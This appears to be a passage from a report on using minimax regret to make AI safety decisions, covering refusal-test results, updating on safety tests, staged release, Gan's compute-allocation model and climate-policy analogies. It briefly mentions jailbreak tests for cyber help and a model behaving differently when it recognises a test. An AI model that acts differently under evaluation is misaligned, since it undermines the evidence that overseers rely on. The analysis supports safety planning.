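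OpenAI did publish test results that help show how well its precautions work. On tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. Assuming equally frequent attempts and no change in other safeguards, the risk from such requests would still rise if each success did more than five times as much harm. That is possible because Astra is much better at cyberattacks, and the refusal rate does not measure the harm from each success.

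A limit on remaining risk can lead to a different choice from minimax regret. In the running example, suppose the developer's framework required the cheapest action that kept the highest admissible risk below 4%. Monitoring leaves a risk of up to 5% and delay up to 3%, so the developer would delay, as it would under minimax regret. If delay cost 34 units instead of 15, the framework would still require it, even though cancelling would remove all the risk for one more unit. Under minimax regret, the developer would switch to monitoring.

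Thresholds do have a practical advantage over every rule in the table, because people can agree to act without first agreeing on *p*. OpenAI announced its August precautions the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. A company that had to settle its credal set first might have spent weeks arguing about it. A threshold written in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide, after seeing the results, that the capability was not so dangerous after all.

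This advantage depends on clear requirements that the company cannot easily change. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 version is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI says its recent changes tighten its standards. But a company that can rewrite a threshold as its models reach it has much the same freedom as one that adjusts the bounds of its credal set after calculating the regrets.

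## Learning, updating and changing course

A developer that changes its risk estimates after a test may be evading its own rules or may have learned something. A developer with a single probability distribution can learn by conditioning, or replacing each probability with the probability given the test result. The standard extension to a credal set is to drop any distribution that gave the result zero probability and condition each of the others separately.

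### When strong evidence changes nothing

Halpern and Leung use their delivery robot again to show how this method can fail. The robot has broken either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes, and a truthful passer-by now reports that the first 100 are good. The chance that the first 100 are all good is 90% if one cupcake is broken but only about 35% if ten are, so the report is evidence that only one is broken.

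Separate conditioning ignores that difference. The distribution with one broken cupcake still assigns probability 1 to one being broken, now somewhere among the last 900, and the distribution with ten still assigns probability 1 to ten being broken. Both stay in the set, so the robot faces the same decision as before. The same would happen if the passer-by had found the first 990 cupcakes good. The distribution with ten broken gave that result a chance of less than one in 10²³, yet the robot would keep that distribution and conclude that all ten unchecked cupcakes might be broken.

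*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, a later paper by the same pair, describes a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 10% to 90%. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the range for the next toss is still 10% to 90%, though most people would expect a figure near 80%. Under each distribution in the set, the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is fixed, so conditioning on past tosses doesn't change the forecast for the next one.

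Conditioning on new evidence can widen a range of probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern repeat an example of Peter Walley's in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 50%. Once the first coin has landed, that probability could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Weighting distributions by their predictions

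Halpern and Leung's remedy is to give each distribution a weight and update it according to how well the distribution predicted the evidence:

new weight = (old weight × probability the distribution gave the evidence) / (largest such product in the set).

Under minimax weighted expected regret, each probability distribution has a weight, and the best-supported distribution always has a weight of 1. For each action, the decision maker multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight and finds the largest result. The decision maker then chooses the action whose largest result is smallest.

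If both distributions start with a weight of 1, the passer-by's report lowers the weight on ten cupcakes being broken to 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. Carrying on has a regret of 10,000 if ten are broken, which now counts as about 3,900. Stopping to count has a regret of 4,999 either way, which still counts in full because the weight on one being broken is still 1. The robot would have stopped to count before the report, but now it carries on because 3,900 is less than 4,999. In the coin example, an 80% chance of heads keeps a weight of 1, while 75% gets about 0.5, 70% gets 0.08, and a fair coin gets about four in a billion.

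These weights are not probabilities, so giving two distributions a weight of 1 means only that the decision maker has no view on which is more likely. Halpern and Leung prove that the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference. If the source of the evidence is stable, the weights almost surely concentrate on the distributions closest to the truth, and the rule eventually leads to the same choices as minimising expected loss.

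Halpern and Leung weight ex post regret. The table below applies their weights to the developer's ex ante regrets instead, an adaptation made for this example that their axioms do not cover. The credal set contains only the two end distributions, with *p* at 0.1% and 10%. The developer runs a safety test that has a 0.9 probability of a clean result under the low-risk distribution and 0.5 under the high-risk one. The result does not change *p* within either distribution. After a clean result, the high-risk distribution gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After a failed result, the high-risk distribution keeps a weight of 1 and the low-risk distribution gets 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

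| Action | Maximum regret before the test | Weighted maximum after a clean result | Weighted maximum after a failed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 65 | 36.1 | 65 |
| Add monitoring | 20 | 11.1 | 20 |
| Delay for safety work | 14.3 | 14.3 | 10 |
| Cancel | 34 | 34 | 6.8 |

The developer switches from delay to monitoring if the test result is clean, and to cancelling if the test fails. With separate conditioning, the set would stay the same and the developer would delay after either result, so the test would waste money.

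The figure of 11.1 is not a guarantee, however, because monitoring is 20 units worse than cancelling if *p* is 10%. The developer has swapped an action that could never be more than 14.3 units worse than the best one for an action that could be 20 units worse, because the evidence makes a *p* of 10% look less plausible. This is reasonable, but it loses part of what made minimax regret attractive.

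The choice also depends on how often a dangerous model would pass the test. If the high-risk distribution gave a clean result a probability above about 0.64, the developer would still delay. The developer could investigate this probability by running the test on models it had deliberately made unsafe. A clean result would not change the weights if both distributions gave it the same probability, so this method cannot make up for missing evidence about conditions that no test reproduces.

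A cruder remedy, which Halpern and Leung attribute to Epstein and Schneider, is to drop any distribution whose likelihood, as a fraction of the highest likelihood, falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would keep the high-risk distribution after a clean result and delay release. With a threshold of 0.6, the developer would drop that distribution and release the model unchanged. Weighting the distributions avoids this jump between extremes.

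### Evidence of uncertain quality

Five clean test results in a row, if independent given *p*, would lower the high-risk distribution's weight to about 0.05, and the developer would release the model unchanged. But if the test misses the same problems each time, five runs provide hardly more evidence than one. Halpern and Leung warn that their updating method is appropriate only if the same distribution generates all the observations. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would violate that condition, as would one that the developer retrains between tests.

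Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study a learner who does not know how reliable the evidence is. In their simplest case, two possibilities are equally likely and a single signal favours one of them. The signal's accuracy could be anything from 50%, which is useless, to 100%. If the learner knew the accuracy, they would assign the favoured possibility a probability between 50% and 100%. Regret is the squared gap between the probability they actually assign and the one they would assign if they knew the accuracy, so they minimise maximum regret by assigning 75%.

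With many signals of the same fixed and informative quality, this cautious learner eventually finds the truth, but slowly. Its error shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of signals, while an informed learner's error shrinks exponentially in the number itself. Roughly, if the informed learner needs ten times as much evidence to reach some higher standard, the cautious one needs a hundred times as much. Not knowing how good a test is can therefore slow learning a great deal, which is a reason to study the test as well as the model.

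### Plans that the developer will not carry out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one that arises when a series of choices serves someone badly, although each choice seemed suitable. Hayashi argues that people who minimise regret face such problems because new information changes their beliefs and because earlier choices or the passage of time remove some of their options.

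The safety test is an example of a change in beliefs. Before running it, the developer can compare complete plans, each naming an action for either result. The best plan is to add monitoring after a clean result and cancel after a failed one. Its regret is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 34 = 7.5 at *p* = 0.1%, and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 at *p* = 10%. But a developer who conditions each distribution separately will delay after either result, with a maximum regret of 14.3. It abandons its plan whatever the result, and could have predicted this before the test. If it used the weights above, it would follow the plan.

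Grünwald and Halpern study worst expected loss rather than regret, but they explain a similar conflict as the difference between two games. If an opponent must pick the distribution before the observation, the agent should follow the best advance plan. If the opponent can pick after seeing the observation, the agent should condition on each possible observation separately. A hidden flaw is already in the model before the test begins, so it fits the first game and favours the advance plan. Criminals who read a published test report before deciding how to attack are more like the opponent in the second game.

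Losing an option can have the same effect, even when nobody learns anything. Suppose the developer chooses delay from its four actions, then signs a supply contract that makes cancelling impossible. Although it never intended to cancel, it now switches to monitoring, as the earlier comparison of menus showed.

### The student who never studies

A decision maker sometimes loses an option by postponing. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* describes a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. The paper uses algebra, but these numbers satisfy its conditions. Each day of play adds 10 units. Studying on both days adds 24 if the exam is hard and nothing if it is easy. Never studying subtracts 18 if the exam is hard.

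| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day 1 | Largest regret on day 2, open options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 24 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Play, then study | 10 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Play both days | 2 | 20 | 22 | 8 |

On the first day, playing and then studying has the smallest maximum regret, so the student plays. On the second day, she can no longer study on both days, so the best result she can still get if the exam is hard has fallen from 24 to 10. This lowers the regret of playing again from 22 to 8, while studying now has a regret of 10. She therefore drops her plan to study and plays again, although she has learned nothing new about the exam.

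A developer can postpone a safety measure in the same way. It might spend this quarter on new features and plan to do the safety work next quarter. By then the full programme is no longer possible, so even the best remaining precaution would achieve less if the model is dangerous. Skipping the work now carries less regret, so the developer skips it. Each delay weakens the case for acting at the next opportunity, even though the risk has not changed.

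This depends on the size of the losses. If the student would lose more than 20 units by never studying, she would study on the second day. Minimax regret is therefore more likely to permit postponing a measure against moderate harm than one against catastrophe. Companies also postpone things for simpler reasons. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) explain procrastination by self-control problems that people are only partly aware of. A better benchmark would not fix those problems.

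### Keeping lapsed options in the comparison

The student can avoid the reversal by continuing to measure regret against the plan she has given up. Studying on the second day then has a regret of 14 and playing has a regret of 22, as on the first day, so she studies. Likewise, a developer that still included cancelling when calculating regret after signing its contract would stick to the delay. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* proves that, in general, preferences never reverse if the decision maker learns nothing new and keeps every initially available plan in the menu used to calculate regret. The decision maker still chooses only from the plans that remain possible.

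Many philosophers and economists would object that lost options are irrelevant. If they counted, two companies with the same model, evidence and remaining choices could act differently because one of them was once able to cancel. But Hayashi shows that a decision maker who considers only the options still open can be fully consistent over time only if its choice between two options never depends on what else is available, which rules out minimax regret. A developer using minimax regret must therefore either let lost options influence its decisions or risk abandoning its plans. For safety work, letting them influence decisions seems the smaller fault, because the original comparison persuaded everyone to accept the plan.

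Keeping lapsed options is not enough once new information arrives. In the paper's second version of the exam, the student will learn after the first day whether it is hard or easy, but not whether it is long or short. Under one distribution, which has a weight of 1, the exam is certain to be hard and short. Under the other, which has a weight of 0.6, it is equally likely to be hard and long, easy and short, or easy and long. Studying on the second day has a regret of 1 if the exam is hard and short and 5 if it is easy and short. Playing has a regret of 3 if the exam is long.

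| What the student knows | Weighted maximum regret of studying on day 2 | Weighted maximum regret of playing on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The exam is hard | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The exam is easy | 2.5 | 1.5 |

She plans to study before she learns whether the exam is hard, but once she learns, she will play whether it is hard or not. Before she learns, the two regrets of playing through a long exam add up to 0.6 + 0.6, because both come from the distribution with the lower weight. The regrets of studying do not add up, because they come from different distributions and the rule counts only the worse one. Once she knows whether the exam is hard, only one of the two regrets of playing still applies.

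### Rectangularity and its price

A condition called rectangularity prevents these reversals. A credal set is rectangular if any probability it allows for an observation can be combined with any conditional distribution it allows after each result. Epstein and Schneider introduced the general form for decision makers who judge options by their worst expected utility. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* extends the condition to weighted regret and proves that a set meeting the extended condition produces no reversals if options that are no longer available stay in the menu.

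The developer's set of two distributions is not rectangular. In one, a clean result has probability 0.9 and *p* is 0.1%. In the other, a clean result has probability 0.5 and *p* is 10%. To make the set rectangular, the developer would have to add combinations such as a 0.9 probability of a clean result followed by a *p* of 10%. The worst case could then differ after each result, and the best advance plan would be to delay regardless, with a maximum regret of 14.3. The developer would then act consistently, because the test result would no longer affect its decision.

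Grünwald and Halpern give a similar case, in which an observation that almost identifies the true distribution becomes uninformative once the set is made rectangular. So rectangularity is a poor reason to enlarge a credal set, though a rectangular set suits a developer that already thinks the risk after a clean result is unrelated to the chance of getting one.

### Releasing in stages and committing in advance

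Staged release is meant to let a developer learn before it takes the full risk, but it may learn little from a first stage without a catastrophe. Even if that stage carried the entire risk of an unchanged release, the chance of no catastrophe would be 99.9% under the low-risk distribution and 90% under the high-risk one. The high-risk distribution would still have a weight of 0.90 afterward, and the developer would still choose to delay a similar model. It would do better to look for warning signs that are common if the model is dangerous and rare if it is not. If the first customers are unusually trustworthy, their experience is also weaker evidence about the risk of releasing the model to everyone else.

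A bad first stage creates a different temptation, to continue despite having planned to stop. Hayashi's investor had planned to sell if his stock fell by 7. Once it has fallen, he compares only selling at that loss and holding for an overall gain of 4 or loss of 16. Selling has a maximum regret of 11 and holding has a maximum regret of 9, so he holds. If he still counted the option of selling at the start for no gain or loss, which is no longer available, holding would have a maximum regret of 16 and he would sell as planned. A developer that has launched may similarly continue through early trouble because it no longer compares its choices with never launching.

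A developer can protect itself by writing down, before each stage, which options it is comparing and what it will do after each result. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* draws a parallel with drug regulators, who may publish an approval rule and then reject a drug that satisfies it. A written rule is of limited use unless someone outside the team can hold the developer to it.

But some plans should be abandoned. The same paper gives an example in which an established treatment succeeded for 550 of 1,000 patients and a new one for 99 of 100. A rule chosen before the data arrive to minimise maximum regret picks the established treatment, because it subtracts half the number of patients from each treatment's successes, which gives 50 for the established treatment and 49 for the new one. Few doctors would make that choice. The rule assumes that patients are assigned by coin toss,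 which would almost never produce such unequal groups, but the paper also finds less extreme disagreements between the rule and standard tests, particularly when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

The developer could face the same problem with a weaker test, one with a 0.8 probability of a clean result under the high-risk distribution. If the developer rules out lotteries, the plan with the smallest maximum regret, 13.3, is to delay after a clean result and only add monitoring after a failed one. This plan uses the test result as a lottery between delay and monitoring. No board could defend relaxing its precautions because a model had failed. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* suggests checking, for each possible result, whether the planned action would still seem convincing afterwards. A developer should do this before it commits, while it can still change the plan without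 knowing the result.

A developer that cannot bind itself should at least predict its own behaviour. Suppose a student knows that she will not study tomorrow if she skips today. Her realistic options are to study on both days, with a maximum regret of 20, or on neither, with a maximum regret of 22, so she starts today. Similarly, a developer that has already postponed the same safety work twice has good reason to assume it will do so again, and to start now.

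## Published uses in AI safety budgeting and climate policy

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a preprint dated November 2026, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan applies minimax regret to how much safety work a developer starting now should do and what it should give up for that work. Climate economists have used the rule for much longer, also to compare a known cost today with an uncertain disaster later.

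### How Gan's model works

The model describes one AI company during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The company's computing power doubles every six months. At "full speed", the company puts 50% of its computing power into research that makes AI models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months.

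The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Every month spent with a capable model carries some risk, and so does every increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks in the same proportion:

hazard = (risk per month + risk per unit of capability gained × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge).

If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed this is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

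Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Half of the learning continues without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Raising that share from 5% to 14.5% speeds up learning by only about 35%. After 18 months, the accumulated knowledge would cut the hazard to 12% of what it would be without that knowledge, compared with 21% at full speed.

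The extra compute has to come from customers or from capability research. A regulator sets two limits: customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Taking compute from capability research delays both better models and the end of the takeoff, when that research stops and frees its compute, whereas taking it from customers causes no delay. Under "full redeployment", customers can use all the freed compute and their share jumps to 95%, so any delay deprives them of a lot of services. They lose much less from a delay under "no redeployment", where they can use none of the freed compute and their share stays at 45%.

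### Choosing shares before knowing the technology

In the minimax regret exercise, the regulator must choose constant shares before learning how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible technologies. Some make safety research more or less productive than the baseline. In others, early knowledge loses half its value by the end, learning depends on the amount of safety compute instead of its share, or the danger continues after the takeoff. Three of the 13 include capability spillover, where safety work also makes models more capable, and each unit of safety compute speeds up progress as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research.

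Gan measures the ex ante regret of fixed shares as the increase in catastrophe probability, in percentage points, over the best constant shares that someone who knew the technology could choose. The fixed shares must stay within both limits under all 13 technologies. Gan compares 11,804 combinations of shares, spaced half a percentage point apart, and repeats the comparison for larger service budgets.

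| Service budget | Redeployment | Capability research | Safety research | Worst regret | Worst regret without spillover | Worst regret if only customers give up compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Full | 50% | 14.5% | 5.90 | 0.00 | 5.90 |
| 11.5% | None | 41% | 14% | 4.86 | 0.15 | 8.92 |
| 34.5% | Full | 49.5% | 30.5% | 6.52 | 0.28 | 6.69 |
| 34.5% | None | 29.5% | 27% | 7.37 | 0.10 | 13.37 |
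| 69.1% | Full | 36.5% | 41.5% | 7.78 | 0.17 | 10.65 |
| 69.1% | None | 21.5% | 41% | 8.36 | 0.17 | 23.58 |

At the 11.5% budget, the regret from not knowing the technology is at most 0.15 points if there is no spillover. In 12 variants of the model with different assumptions, the regret without spillover never exceeded 1.13 points. All the extra safety compute comes from customers under full redeployment, but the chosen rule takes it from capability research if there is no redeployment. A regulator who insisted on taking it from customers in the second case would raise the worst regret from 4.86 to 8.92 points.

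The results for six of the 13 technologies at the 11.5% budget show where the regret comes from. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Technology | Risk at full speed | Risk, full redeployment | Regret | Risk, no redeployment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00 | 58.05 | 0.00 | 55.32 | 0.10 |
| A quarter of baseline productivity | 97.92 | 96.75 | 0.00 | 96.69 | 0.04 |
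| Learning depends on amount of compute | 59.22 | 35.23 | 0.00 | 30.97 | 0.00 |
| Spillover | 75.00 | 58.68 | 5.44 | 56.13 | 4.55 |
| Amount of compute matters, with spillover | 59.22 | 36.18 | 5.90 | 32.13 | 4.86 |
| Danger continues after takeoff | 99.98 | 99.25 | 0.00 | 98.80 | 0.00 |

Both chosen rules have their maximum regret under the same technology, in which the amount of compute matters and safety work spills over into capability. Gan does not name the worst technology for the rule with a regret of 8.92, but it can be worked out from the table. That rule has the same shares as the one chosen under full redeployment, so its risk with this technology is also 36.18%. An informed regulator facing no redeployment could have reached 32.13 − 4.86 = 27.27%. The difference is 8.91 points, which matches 8.92 apart from rounding, and no other technology gives a regret close to that.

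In the running example, lax and strict actions had their largest regrets at opposite ends of the interval. Here both have their largest regret at the same end, because lost services count towards the budget but not towards regret, so a regulator can only regret having done too little for safety.

The regret-maximising technology is also one of the safest. If the danger continues after the takeoff, the rule chosen under full redeployment has no regret but leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. Nothing else the regulator could afford would have done noticeably better. A low maximum regret is therefore very weak evidence about whether the company should go ahead.

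### Why spillover matters so much

Spillover raises the risk under the fixed shares only slightly, from 58.05% to 58.68%, so earlier dangerous capabilities account for little of the regret. Most of it comes from a missed opportunity to do more safety research. When safety work also improves the models, customers get better service earlier and lose less overall. A regulator who knew this could use the saving for more safety research and reduce the risk to about 53.2%. A regulator who doesn't know cannot risk this, because without spillover the larger safety shares would exceed the service budget.

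Under full redeployment, knowing in advance whether spillover is present would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not change it. Gan cautions that the comparison assumes free and perfectly accurate information.

Such information might be hard to get. By the model's formulas, spillover would end the takeoff only about six days early under the fixed shares, although this would cut customers' losses by roughly a third. Nobody could recognise a six-day difference in a process expected to last about 18 months. A company would do better to track directly how often its capability teams use results from safety research. It could also start with a share it is sure to afford and raise it if customers lose less than expected, but the exercise does not include rules that change during the takeoff.

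### How far to trust the result

The hazard is an assumption. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another judgement from the AI Futures Project's example. There are no data on past takeoffs to check either number against.

The exercise is also a weak test of minimax regret against other rules, because the budget largely determines the choice. Under full redeployment, the chosen shares are the best on the grid for all ten technologies without spillover, so a regulator who averaged over those ten with any weights would choose them too. In both redeployment cases, a regulator who looked only at the highest probability of catastrophe would reach the same decision, to the precision Gan reports.

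The 13 technologies leave out some uncertainties that could change the decision. One is how quickly customers' benefit from extra compute diminishes. If it diminishes faster than Gan assumes, the best constant rule for a known technology can cut capability research to 37.9% even under full redeployment. Another is whether customers can redeploy the freed compute at all. The rule that cuts research to 41% stays within the budget if they cannot, but if they can, they would lose about 21% of their services by the model's formulas. A regulator who did not know whether customers could use the compute, and had to stay within the budget either way, would probably have to take most of the compute from customers and accept a worst-case regret close to 8.9 points.

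The results also depend on which options are compared. For a known baseline technology, a rule that does most of its safety research early lowers the risk to 51%, about seven percentage points below the fixed shares. The calculated regret is zero here because constant shares are compared only with other constant shares. The grid causes a similar but smaller problem, since a combination between grid points could beat the best one on the grid. The 13 technologies also leave gaps. For example, a technology with half as much spillover is not a mixture of those with and without it, so the calculation gives no guarantee for it.

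The model contains a single company with no aims of its own. A rival appears only as the reason for the 12-month deadline, so slowing down can never provoke the reckless response that changed the developer's choice in the running example. Gan also discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result after checking it. An independent replication would be more useful than more precise results.

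### The longer record in climate policy

Climate economists compare policies with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, emissions, temperature and the damage from warming. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 such models by combining five projections of population and growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of damage. They found the best emissions path for each model, then tested each path in all 100 models.

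Within each model, they averaged over uncertain parameters with accepted probability distributions. They had no accepted probabilities for the models themselves, so they used minimax regret to choose between the paths. The developer could likewise average over a monitor's measured error rate within each account of how a catastrophe might happen, then use minimax regret across the accounts.

The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and removes carbon from the air afterwards. About 80% of the 100 paths reach net zero later than that, and 30% reach it after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C across the models and averages 2.2°C. Over all 10,000 combinations of path and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case.

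Rennels and colleagues attribute this caution to an asymmetry in regret. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. The highest regrets mostly occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth. A path designed for a world of naturally low emissions also does badly if emissions turn out to be high.

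They also calculated the path that maximises average welfare when every model has equal weight. It eliminates emissions nearly 30 years later, and they attribute the delay to using averages instead of regret. Their results cast doubt on that explanation. They report that, among the same 100 paths, the one with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, as it was under a single distribution, so plain averaging over those paths would also choose one that reaches zero in 2050. The later date comes from a path outside that set, which they optimised separately. The 30-year gap seems to result more from comparing different sets of paths than from an aversion to regret.

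Earlier studies used far fewer models. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes Iverson's 2012 study, which applied minimax regret to DICE, the best-known climate-economy model. The study treated three things as uncertain: how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, how much damage warming does, and how much weight to give the environment against growth. According to Rennels and colleagues, the first two each had three possible values, which makes nine combinations before counting the weights. The weights reflect a disagreement about values rather than facts. A developer could likewise let the loss from a catastrophe vary across the credal set instead of fixing it at 1,000 units, though regrets measured with different values are harder to compare.

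Cai reports later uses of minimax regret beyond emissions targets, including one on investment in agricultural research. Rennels and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad that treated the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today, as one of the uncertainties. The study supported a rate of 2%.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from the climate studies may be that calculating regret for every combination of policy and model shows which disagreements matter, and so where more research would help. The disagreements that matter are about the damage from warming and the path of the economy in climate policy, and about capability spillover in Gan's model. A developer could make these calculations without accepting minimax regret as its final rule.

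Minimax regret favours precaution when too little precaution does much more harm than too much, so the climate result does not show that it favours precaution in general. In the running example, the maximum regret of releasing the model unchanged is only about twice that of cancelling, and the two are equal once the credal set includes the less careful rival. Cutting emissions can be wasteful, but the climate models include nothing like a rival who emits more because others have cut back.

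Climate models also rest on better evidence than models of AI catastrophe. Rennels and colleagues drew every component from published research, and their climate models reproduce past temperatures. But when they extended one damage estimate over centuries, it gave the absurd result that warming would make cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer, so they capped the gain at 500% of a country's output. The cap was sensible, but it was a judgment about an extreme case, and extreme cases determine the answer in this method. Models of AI catastrophe have no record to fit, so building them would require more such judgments, with less basis for making them.

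The timing also differs. The climate paths run to 2300, and governments can revise their policies as evidence arrives, although the study leaves out this learning. Gan's company has about 18 months and cannot recover from a loss of control.

### What developers disclose

Company statements contain some of the inputs for a regret calculation. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, compute for paying customers made up at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of that year. The remaining 73% or more includes research, free users and internal work. If capability research alone takes more than 64%, slowing that research is preferable in Gan's model to taking compute from customers, even with full redeployment. But capability research's share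 is uncertain because, according to the filing, the company plans its compute as a single pool and not by workload.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. The pledge resembles the fixed shares in Gan's exercise, but a percentage alone does not show which alternatives a company considered or how badly each could have turned out. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers monitoring, internal controls and independent audits. Gan points out that it reserves no compute for safety research and does not settle who should give up compute. As Gan describes them, the pledge and the accord are evidence of safety spending and oversight, but they do not show that companies used minimax regret.

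A company that wanted to try minimax regret could begin with a smaller decision, such as how many safety tests to run. Economists already use the rule to plan experiments. In Opocher's framework, a researcher with a fixed budget decides, before seeing any data, what data to collect, how to analyse them and how the results will determine the recommendation. The researcher looks for the plan whose regret, averaged over the samples it might produce, is smallest in the worst case. Opocher stresses that the guarantee applies to the plan and not to the resulting recommendation, so a company could not cite it afterwards as proof that a particular release was safe.
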